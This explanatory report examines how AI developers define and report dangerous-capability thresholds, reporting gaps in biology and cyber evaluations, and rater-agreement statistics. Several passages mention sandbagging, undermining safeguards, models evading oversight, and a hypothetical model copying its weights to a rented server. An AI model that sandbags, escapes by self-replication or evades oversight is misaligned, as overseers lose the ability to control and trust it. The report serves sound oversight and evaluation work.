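Meta's 2025 framework uses OpenAI's labels, High and Critical, but defines them differently. A model is High if it gives significant help towards a catastrophic scenario but doesn't make the scenario possible. It is Critical if it would uniquely enable such a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk sufficiently in the planned deployment. OpenAI decides whether a model is Critical from its capability and then works out the safeguards. At Meta, a good safeguard can keep a model from being labelled Critical, so two equally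 capable models could get different labels.

xAI's framework of August 2025 is further still from the others. One of its criteria for release was that the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. This is a number, which makes it easy to check, but it measures refusals and leaves the model's capability open.

Safeguards also complicate Anthropic's levels, though the company keeps safeguards separate from capability. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Fable is available for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to vetted people and organisations. The CB-1 judgement applies to the underlying model, so a table of capability levels would list the two products identically, even though an attacker would find them very different.

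### Categories of different width

Anthropic and OpenAI set their thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological risks on a separate list of research areas, for which it is still developing threat models and tests. Google DeepMind and Amazon each set a single threshold for all of CBRN. METR's template has a CBRN heading but defines a level for only two of the four kinds of weapon.

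The width of a category affects what a result means. If OpenAI finds that a model is below High for biological and chemical risks, anyone who records this as "CBRN: below High" adds a threshold decision about nuclear weapons that OpenAI never made. If Google DeepMind announced that a model had reached CBRN uplift 1, readers couldn't tell from the label alone whether the concern was biological, nuclear or both, although the company could explain this in the accompanying text.

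Biological risk probably drives most of these decisions, so treating CB and CBRN as equivalent will often do little harm. Still, "chemical and biological" is a better table heading than "CBRN", which makes some results look more complete than they are. The narrower heading can cover results from all the developers, as long as the table notes which thresholds are broader.

The mismatch is even larger for manipulation. The EU Code lists it as one of four risks, and Google DeepMind has a Critical Capability Level for it, but OpenAI handles persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. An empty cell for OpenAI would mean that the company handles the subject in another document, not that it had tested its models and found no problem.

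Developers now publish more documents because new laws require them to explain their practices. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that relates its practices to California's law on frontier AI and to the EU Code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic tests its models under both the Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework. A level copied into a table should therefore come with the name and version of the document that defines it.

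### Where replication and AI research belong

Developers disagree even more about where autonomous replication belongs. OpenAI lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" among its research areas, alongside long-range autonomy, sandbagging and undermining safeguards. None of these areas has a High or Critical level, whereas AI self-improvement, a separate category, has both.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, treated autonomous replication as a separate warning sign. The October 2024 revision replaced this with a checkpoint for general autonomy and a threshold for AI research. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic described the autonomy benchmark as tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* uses "autonomy" more broadly. Its "Autonomy threat model 1" is misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning harm from a model that pursues goals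 its developer didn't intend. The second is automated AI research.

The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, had an autonomy level for a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware. Later versions dropped that level. They include levels for AI research and an exploratory approach to models that might use reasoning to evade human oversight.

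If a tester got a model to copy its weights to a rented server and keep the copy running, OpenAI would place the result in a research area that has no threshold. Anthropic would treat it as evidence about misalignment if the model did it unprompted, but the result would have little bearing on Anthropic's AI research threshold, because a copy doesn't necessarily speed up research. Someone sorting results under "autonomy" might average this one with a score for writing machine-learning code, and the average would not describe either ability.

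There is a reasonable argument for grouping replication with faster AI research, since both depend on long stretches of unsupervised technical work and a model that improves at one will probably improve at the other. But they lead to different harms and call for different safeguards. A company can reduce the risk of replication by securing its weights and networks, but those measures would not stop faster AI research, which the company may fully approve.

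### Definitions that change

Comparing one developer's models over time would seem easier, since a single company writes all the definitions. Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows why it often isn't. Anthropic records these changes:

- In March 2025, version 2.1 split the threshold into two levels. AI R&D-4 was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the next level was a dramatic acceleration in the growth of AI capability.
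- In February 2026, version 3.0 asked whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".
- In April 2026, version 3.1 made clear that this meant doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, since some readers had taken it to mean doubling the productivity of researchers.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach the threshold in Anthropic's policy as of November 2026. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is for the company to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, compared both with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The second route also requires that further acceleration seem likely if the trend continues.

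On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned whether a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy raised the threshold to doing the work of the entire research staff or doubling progress. In November the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 again reported a model below the AI research threshold. A model that could do all the entry-level work and nothing harder would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one, so the two negative results don't establish that little changed in those nine months.

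Anthropic also changed its biological levels. In March 2025 it added a CBRN threshold for substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, "to better track the threat model of concern". By September the test was whether a model could functionally replace rare expert talent. The category had narrowed from CBRN to chemical and biological, and the threshold now described the scarce skill a model would provide instead of the attacker's resources.

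These changes can be improvements. The April clarification, for example, removed an ambiguity that could have led two careful reviewers to opposite answers. Developers also learn from testing which abilities matter, so under a fixed policy they would soon be testing for the wrong things. However, a rise or fall in results after a revision may come from the change in wording.

A developer can also change what a level requires without changing the level's definition. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework raised the security standard for misuse risks. The new standard builds on a level defined by RAND, a research organisation, and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Two models at the same Critical Capability Level could thus have different protection for their weights if they were classified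 under different versions. To build a series that covers both versions, a reader would need the underlying test results to reclassify the older model under the newer rules.

### Reached, treated as reached, not ruled out

Developers also make different kinds of threshold decisions, and tables tend to omit the kind. A developer may say that a model has reached a threshold, which is a claim about what the model can do. It may say that it can't rule the threshold out, which means only that its evidence doesn't show the model to be safely below it. Or it may treat the threshold as reached, which means it has decided to apply the corresponding safeguards, whatever it believes about the model.

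In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cyber capability as a precaution. In August, it considered whether a more capable model, Astra, reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, explains that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold.

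On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical without its earlier qualification. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company had gathered more evidence, run additional evaluations and now believed that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI, Astra could, if suitably equipped, discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human direction. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

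Astra's classification went from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in 25 days. A database that recorded "Critical" on 7 August would have turned out to be correct, but the evidence available that day didn't establish it. If later tests had ruled out that level, the entry would have been wrong, and readers who saw only the label wouldn't have known that the classification was uncertain.

A developer can sensibly act long before it is sure. Let p be the probability that a model is over the threshold, L the loss from leaving out safeguards that turn out to be necessary, and C the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Precaution is worthwhile if

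p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L)

If L is 19 times C, the developer should add the safeguards once p exceeds 5%. The formula is a simplification, and developers don't publish these three numbers, but it shows why "treated as High" can be the right decision about a model that is probably not High. If a company took precautions with ten models that each had a 10% chance of being High, it should expect one of them to be High. A chart counting all ten as High would overstate the number of High models by a factor of ten.

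Weak testing can also produce "cannot rule out". A developer that ran no tests couldn't rule out anything. The phrase is most informative when the developer describes which tests it ran and how close the model came to the threshold. OpenAI's February decision followed the same pattern as the three biological decisions of 2025 that METR cites.

In its September card, Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2. Another company with the same evidence might have written that it could not rule out CB-2. A crosswalk would record Anthropic's wording as a no for CB-2 and might record the other company's as a yes.

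A rating can even change because the developer has become less sure. In the same card, Anthropic raises its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributes this to increased uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. On a graph, the change would make the new model look more dangerous than the last one.

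Anthropic has also done the work that a threshold requires without declaring the threshold crossed. Its policy called for a written case about misalignment risks once a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it but found that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had already promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A table with columns only for "crossed" and "not crossed" would omit the decision to publish this report.

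### How much evidence is enough

Even a clear definition may not specify which test result would meet it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November 2026 system card, Zvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 doesn't trigger CB-2, but asks what kind of higher number would have.

The card describes an exercise in which specialists worked with Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants believed they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2 (13 of 16 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario). But no submission to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model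 overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

The estimates of time saved suggest that the model is much more useful than its predecessor but, judging by the feasibility scores, it still seems far from replacing rare experts. Anthropic's conclusion is plausible because CB-2 is about replacing those experts, not just saving them time. But the definition doesn't give a feasibility score or a number of days at which the answer would change, so an outsider can agree with the decision and still be unable to predict the next one. Zvi describes the method as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes", though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

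Developers and reviewers can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a numerical threshold. The AI research threshold is a doubling, and Anthropic's August 2026 report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

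The estimate is so close to 2 that small choices about the baseline or the data could change the label. Zvi cites another METR estimate of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3, for a more advanced internal model. He argues that Anthropic could not confidently place Mythos 5.2 below the line when a fairly similar model's range extended well above it. The objection has some merit, but the estimate was for a different model, and Anthropic called its assessment uncertain.

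The system card for Mythos 5.2 is dated 9 November. The next day, Anthropic filed an amended prospectus for its planned public share sale, announcing that it had met the AI research threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", as Zinner quotes the filing.

The two statements are compatible, because the card assesses one model and the prospectus assesses the direction of the company's research. It also makes sense to count expectations, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research has happened, and a company that waited for them would make its safety decision late. But outsiders can't check the forecast. The filing doesn't specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when, and METR couldn't publish some of the forecasts it had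 seen because Anthropic had redacted them. In a table for November 2026, a single cell for Anthropic and AI research could correctly be marked "met" or "not met", depending on whether the row stood for the company or its newest model.

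## What published reports leave out

Anyone who wants to check a threshold decision, or to sort models without relying on it, needs the test results and the conditions under which the developer got them. Outsiders mostly find both in model reports (system cards and similar documents published with new models). Several research groups have reviewed these reports and listed what is missing. Some gaps only make a result harder to trust, but others leave readers unable to tell which band, or even which category, it belongs in.

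### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It covers benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. It grades only the reporting, so a poor test can do well if the developer describes it fully. The criteria fall into six groups:

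- Threat relevance: which danger the test relates to, which scores would rule that danger in or out, and an example question.
- Construction and grading: how many questions there are, what form they take, and who or what marks the answers.
- Elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best: the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompting and tools.
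- Performance: average or maximum scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline: how people did on the same test, or why the report has no human comparison.
- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, and any notable disagreement.

There are 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for automatic graders. Counting each set of alternatives once leaves 23.

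*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers judged each criterion separately, then all three settled the disagreements. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full, and eight in full.

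Those figures use the best example of each criterion from any test in any report, so they describe a composite that nobody published. Individual tests scored much lower. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The best-documented test in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23, and the best in Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. None of the three reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

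Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for their time, so a typical report from early 2025 was probably less detailed. They also had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, compiles evidence on nine developers. For OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, it lists the number of questions for several biology tests and mentions an expert baseline for two. On one of these, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%.

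Simula, a Norwegian research institute, found in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in that card. Some results depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

### Which tests get published

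Sorting starts with choosing results, and developers publish different mixtures of tests. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) counted the biological evaluations in the same three reports. Benchmarks, which they defined as closed questions with automatic marking, made up 4 of Anthropic's 10 evaluations, 2 of OpenAI's 4 and 4 of Google DeepMind's 5.

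As percentages, these are 40%, 50% and 80%. Google DeepMind's share is twice Anthropic's, even though each company reported four benchmarks, because Anthropic also reported six evaluations of other kinds, including uplift trials and red-teaming. The shares also depend on how tests are counted. Ho and Berg treated the four parts of LAB-Bench, a general biology benchmark, as one test. Counting them separately would raise Anthropic's share to 7 of 13, or 54%.

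Ho and Berg point out that benchmarks are the only evaluations that outsiders can easily compare across developers. But keeping only the benchmarks would discard six of Anthropic's ten evaluations. Many of the remaining tests were also saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. A low score on such a benchmark is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because written questions leave out much of the practical difficulty of making a weapon.

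Uplift trials address part of that difficulty, but recent reports include few of them. The Future of Life Institute, which considered evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists none for the nine models it examined. Anthropic had run trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the laboratory recovery of a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or another model, Kimi K3. Because the trial had few participants and one large outlier, the developers concluded only that neither model gave novices material help. The trial compared two models, whereas AISI's compared people using a model with people using the internet. AISI's odds ratio of 4.7 and a result from the Beam trial would therefore measure different things, even though both are called "biological uplift".

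### How missing conditions change a score

A model may score low on a test because it refuses to answer, even if it has the capability being tested. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse. If a report doesn't specify which version the developer tested, someone sorting the results may record low capability when the score mostly reflects refusals.

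Risk levels can also be hard to compare because some describe a model with safeguards and others describe it without them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta found that its model Muse Spark met the "high" level for chemical and biological risk without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High based on its capability. A table that listed Muse Spark as moderate and GPT-5.5 as High would compare a model assessed with safeguards to one assessed without them.

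The number of attempts can matter just as much. If a model has an independent chance p of solving a task on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An average one-try score isn't enough to calculate a ten-try score, because the result depends on how the model's successes are spread across tasks. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one try, it will solve about 89% of the tasks within ten independent tries. If it has a 40% chance on half of the tasks and never solves the rest, its one-try score is still 20%, but its ten-try score is only about 50%. Anyone converting the score therefore needs the results for each task.

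The number of attempts a model gets can change its score substantially, and published results don't always make that number clear. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. For cyber tests, the Future of Life Institute lists 12 attempts for OpenAI's professional-level hacking challenges and between 1 and 30 for Meta on a benchmark called Cybench. Its entry for Claude Opus 4.7 on Cybench lists both one attempt and ten beside a score of 96%. According to another entry, Anthropic ran ten trials per challenge and reported one-attempt success, so 96% is probably the average success rate per attempt. Someone who read only the first entry could easily record it as the best of ten.

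Tools can move a score in either direction. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, warns that high-quality tools may mask differences between models. If a search tool finds the right article for two models, they may score the same on a literature test even though one would do much worse without the tool. Withholding tools, or setting them up badly, makes a model look weaker than it would be in practice. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's earlier cyber tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Anyone sorting by the 5% score alone would have put the model in the wrong band by any reasonable cutoff.

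Developers also sometimes leave out part of a benchmark. xAI tested Grok 4.1 on only the text questions of a virology benchmark that often uses images. The score has the benchmark's name but gives no evidence about whether the model can interpret a picture of a failed experiment. The omission could raise or lower the score, since the text questions may be easier or harder than the rest.

The tested model may not be the released one. Beam's trial used a pre-launch version, and Google DeepMind modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round of safety tests, though it described the changes. Further training can add capability or refusals, so an earlier score may be too low or too high for the released model. The Future of Life Institute also took many of its details on Gemini 3.1 Pro from a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, which it discloses in a footnote in its sheets. Anyone who copied the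 table without the footnote would attribute some of the older model's tests to the newer one.

The problem is worse for AI agents, products that combine a model with tools and let it act over many steps. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only 4 of 30 leading agents had formal safety and evaluation documents of their own. For the others, anyone sorting the results would have to rely on tests of the underlying model, which may have used different tools and permissions.

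Without a human baseline, readers can often compare a model only with the developer's previous one. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that the model did somewhat better than its predecessors, which could look like a small improvement in a weak model. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. They note that the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model, which made that comparison uneven.

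### One benchmark, two formats

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) shows how large such a mismatch can be. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, designed it to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. Developers can use it in several formats. In one, the model picks the single correct answer from a list. In another, which SecureBio recommends, the model must pick every correct answer and no wrong ones.

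OpenAI used the first format for o3 and reported 59%. Anthropic used the second for Claude Opus 4. SecureBio later tested o3 with the second format and got 44%. If Opus 4 had scored a hypothetical 50%, it would look 9 points worse than o3 when compared with OpenAI's published score, but 6 points better when compared with o3's score in the same format. If the High band started at 55%, o3 would be rated High in the first format and below High in the second.

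A fixed correction wouldn't solve the problem, because the size of the drop varies between models. OpenAI's earlier model o1 also scored 59% in the easier format but fell 24 points to 35% in the harder one, while o3 fell 15 points. The real improvement from o1 to o3 didn't show in the easier format, perhaps because both models were near the highest score it allowed. The format may not explain the whole drop, since OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

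OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But readers would have needed to know the test well to see how much the format mattered. xAI used a text-only version, so a column headed "VCT" could contain three kinds of score from three developers. The expert score of 22.1% that is often quoted with the benchmark comes from the harder format, so a fair comparison between models and experts has to use that format too.

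Such mismatches are common outside biology. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited more than 100,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. At least one setting needed to reproduce the result was missing from 96.5% of the entries. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had no second figure to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The audit draws on databases and automatically generated summaries, so it may count a setting as missing when the developer mentioned it in a long report.

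Reuel and colleagues propose labeling each score with a path that includes the benchmark, the subset of questions and the scoring rule, rather than just the benchmark's name. The paths for o3's 59% and Opus 4's score would then include different scoring rules, and a database could keep the two scores in separate columns.

### Results without a pass mark

Even when a report states every condition, readers need to know which score would count as dangerous. Ho and Berg found that in mid-2025 none of the evaluations from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta had a clear risk threshold of its own. Anthropic did publish thresholds, but at least one was hard to interpret. In an uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, participants with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that baseline, or 125%. The report didn't give the range of possible scores.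 If the maximum was 100%, a perfect score would have been only four times the baseline, and no model could have reached the threshold.

A report can list test results and then give a reassuring conclusion without explaining how the results support it. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI called the fourth close to saturated. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices the kind of help that would count as High, and it didn't explain which evidence kept them below that level. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and judged that the model didn't help consistently enough at key stages of making a weapon, but it didn't say what score would have changed that judgement. Both companies may have been right, since written tests don't measure laboratory skill. But someone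 sorting the results who disagreed with either judgement couldn't find the source of the disagreement.

Developers can reasonably object that no single number settles such a question, and Reed and colleagues accept this. They suggest that, before testing, developers publish an indicative, non-binding set of results that would point to a higher level, and revise it as they learn more. Anthropic's thresholds for individual tests partly did this in 2025, but its report didn't explain how it would combine results that were above some thresholds and below others.

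According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI has since placed GPT-5.5 below Critical for biology partly because the model fell short of numerical thresholds set in advance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes common criteria for the whole category, such as whether the model's instructions are as accurate and clear as those of a teacher with a PhD, and whether its help leads users to succeed at a given rate. If developers adopted the same criteria, two that reported a "yes" would at least be answering the same question.

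### Blank cells

A missing result is harder to sort than a badly described one, because an empty cell doesn't show why it is empty. The Future of Life Institute's sheets contain several kinds of entry that a simpler table could leave blank or mark as low. The Llama 4 example comes from the 2025 sheet, and the others come from 2026.

| Entry in the sheets | What a reader knows | A safer label |
|---|---|---|
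| Gemini 3.1 Pro, CBRN: below the alert threshold | Google DeepMind tested the model and judged it below the threshold | Tested, below threshold |
| Llama 4, chemical and biological: tests mentioned, but no methods, scope or classification | Meta tested the model but didn't publish the details | Tested, not published |
| GLM-5, external testing before release: none commissioned | The Chinese developer Z.ai confirmed this in a survey | Not tested by outsiders |
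| DeepSeek V4, chemical and biological: "Not Mentioned" | The public record doesn't show whether DeepSeek tested the model | Unknown |
| Grok 4.1, chemical and biological: scores, but no risk level | xAI published results without classifying the model | Scores only |

Alibaba and Mistral have the same "Not Mentioned" entry as DeepSeek for chemical and biological risk. They may have run tests without reporting them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

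A filled cell can also leave out part of its category. According to the 2025 sheet, Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered biological but not chemical risks. A single entry for "chemical and biological" would apply the biological result to chemical weapons, which Anthropic hadn't tested. Z.ai's entry on cyber risk gives a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark on finding software vulnerabilities, but the Future of Life Institute considers the score unrelated to risk assessment. Omitting it would discard evidence about capability, while listing it as a cyber-risk result would imply that Z.ai had published a risk assessment when it hadn't.

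Any summary of the table can change depending on how blanks are treated. Suppose three of five models have risk scores of 40, 60 and 80 out of 100, and the other two are blank. Leaving out the blanks gives an average of 60, and counting them as zero gives 36. If the missing scores could be anything from 0 to 100, the true average for all five models is between 36 and 76. That range is wide, but unlike the two single averages, it doesn't depend on a guess about the missing scores.

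Scores are probably not missing at random, so dropping the blanks may bias the results. A company with an alarming result has a reason to keep it quiet, which would make the missing scores higher than average. A small company with a weak model may not have paid for the tests, which would make them lower. The direction of the error is therefore unclear without more information about each company.

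The inventories also contain errors. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 sheet lists the Gemini 2.5 Pro report as having human and expert baselines, but Reed and colleagues found no human baseline for the report's chemical and biological benchmarks. A reader who needs to rely on a particular cell in an inventory should check the developer's own report.

### Why developers withhold details

Developers have good reasons to leave some details out. A question about why a virus failed to grow in the laboratory, published with its answer, could help someone who has the same problem. Safety researchers call such details information hazards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which a developer promises to publish evaluation information while minimising these hazards and protecting commercially sensitive information. Publishing a whole benchmark can also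 make it unreliable, because later models may be trained on its questions.

McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer omit sensitive details from the public report, show them to an independent third party such as a government safety institute, and publish a statement from that party. Reed and colleagues counted a criterion as met when a developer did this. They also suggest removing the most sensitive parts of an example question, such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. Publishing one example is much less likely to contaminate training data than publishing the full set.

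Information hazards probably don't explain all of the omissions. Ho and Berg point out that Anthropic left out the range of possible scores in its uplift trial, though this would be unlikely to help an attacker. The number of attempts and whether a test included images would also be unlikely to help. Detailed elicitation methods are a harder case, because they could show attackers how to get more out of a model and may also be commercially valuable.

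Outside checks of this kind were rare in the first half of 2026. The Future of Life Institute looked for independent reviews that verified developers' own dangerous-capability tests and recorded "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. METR's later review of Anthropic's section on automated research drew on unpublished data and is close to what McCaslin and colleagues had in mind. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and give the auditor access to unredacted versions of the documents they publish under the law.

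A third party's statement can make a result more trustworthy without making it easier to sort into a risk category. If a government institute confirmed that a developer had run a virology test properly, readers would still need to know whether the model had one attempt or ten, and whether it had to find one correct answer or all of them. Developers can publish those conditions without revealing the test questions.

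## Whether raters put the same thing in the same category

Two people sorting the same results could put them in different categories even if developers published every condition of every test. To measure this, researchers usually have two or more people label the same items separately and count how often they agree. The count can be high even when the raters disagree about every item that matters.

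### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who assigned labels at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each rater used every label as often as they actually did but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on every item and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

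Suppose two raters go through 100 test results and decide whether each one belongs in a certain category. They agree on 95. If the category is common, they might both mark the same 48 results, with the first rater marking 3 others and the second marking 2 others. The first has then marked 51 results and the second 50, so

p_e = 0.51 × 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.50 = 0.50

κ = (0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.90

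Now suppose the category is rare. The first rater marks 3 results, the second marks 2, and none of them coincide. The raters still agree on 95 results, because they left the same 95 unmarked. But now

p_e = 0.03 × 0.02 + 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.9512

κ = (0.95 − 0.9512) / (1 − 0.9512) ≈ −0.02

When almost every result gets the same label, raw agreement is high whether or not raters can recognise the exceptions. This is called the prevalence problem, and it matters in safety evaluations because the most severe results are usually rare. A project could accurately report 95% agreement on which results are catastrophic even if no two raters ever gave that label to the same result.

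Kappa is also unstable when a category is rare. If the first rater had also marked one of the second rater's two items, kappa would have been 0.39, and if the first rater had marked both, it would have been 0.80. Including more severe items makes kappa more stable, but this takes a large sample. If 3% of results belong in the category, raters need about 1,000 results to see 30 that do. Researchers can deliberately pick more severe items instead, but the resulting kappa applies to the mixture they picked and may not hold for results as they normally arrive.

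### What the other measures add

The table compares several measures on the two invented examples.

| | Common category | Rare category |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters mark it | 48 | 0 |
| Only the first rater marks it | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second rater marks it | 2 | 2 |
| Neither marks it | 47 | 95 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.90 | −0.02 |
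| Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on the category itself | 95% | 0% |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, so it can be used when ten people each sort part of a large database. It doesn't solve the prevalence problem, and here it gives almost the same values as kappa.

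Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, p_e = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the raters mark. In the rare case, π is 0.025 and p_e is about 0.05, so AC1 is 0.95. Researchers use AC1 because kappa can be very low even when raters agree about nearly everything. Using AC1 is reasonable if the main job is to clear harmless items, but 0.95 is badly misleading for someone who wants to know whether raters can spot a catastrophic result.

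Agreement on the category itself is the simplest measure in the table. It is twice the number of items that both raters marked, divided by the total number of marks they made. This gives 96/101 in the common case and 0/5 in the rare one. The measure doesn't correct for chance, but a reader would immediately see the problem with the rare category. Raters should report it for each category separately, because the common categories alone can produce a good overall kappa.

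Weighted kappa is for ordered labels such as severity levels, where confusing Low with Medium is a smaller error than confusing Low with Critical. A common version weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the labels. Suppose two raters grade 40 incidents on a four-level scale, each uses every level ten times, and they agree on 30. Ordinary kappa is 0.67. Weighted kappa is 0.90 if all ten disagreements are between the two lowest levels, and 0.10 if they are all between the lowest and highest levels.

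### Three things to agree about

A report that raters agreed can mean they agreed on whether a response meets the scoring rule, which category it belongs to, or how severe it is. High agreement on the first is no evidence of agreement on the other two. Two graders with an answer key may agree almost every time on whether a model answered a virology question correctly. They could still disagree about whether the question belongs under CBRN or only tests ordinary laboratory knowledge, and about how much harm a model that answers it could enable.

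In incident monitoring, raters could agree on which reports match a category and still disagree on the amount of harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used a language model to match incident reports to a precise yes-or-no question. In what they call a sanity check, kappa was 0.69 and 0.81 between the model and a human, and 0.56 and 0.68 between humans. They also asked how often chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025, the model found 12 full matches in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents drawn mostly from news reports. Some entries described one person and others whole groups of users, so the estimated number of harmful cases for the same 12 matches ran from 10,014 to 110,025, a factor of 11.

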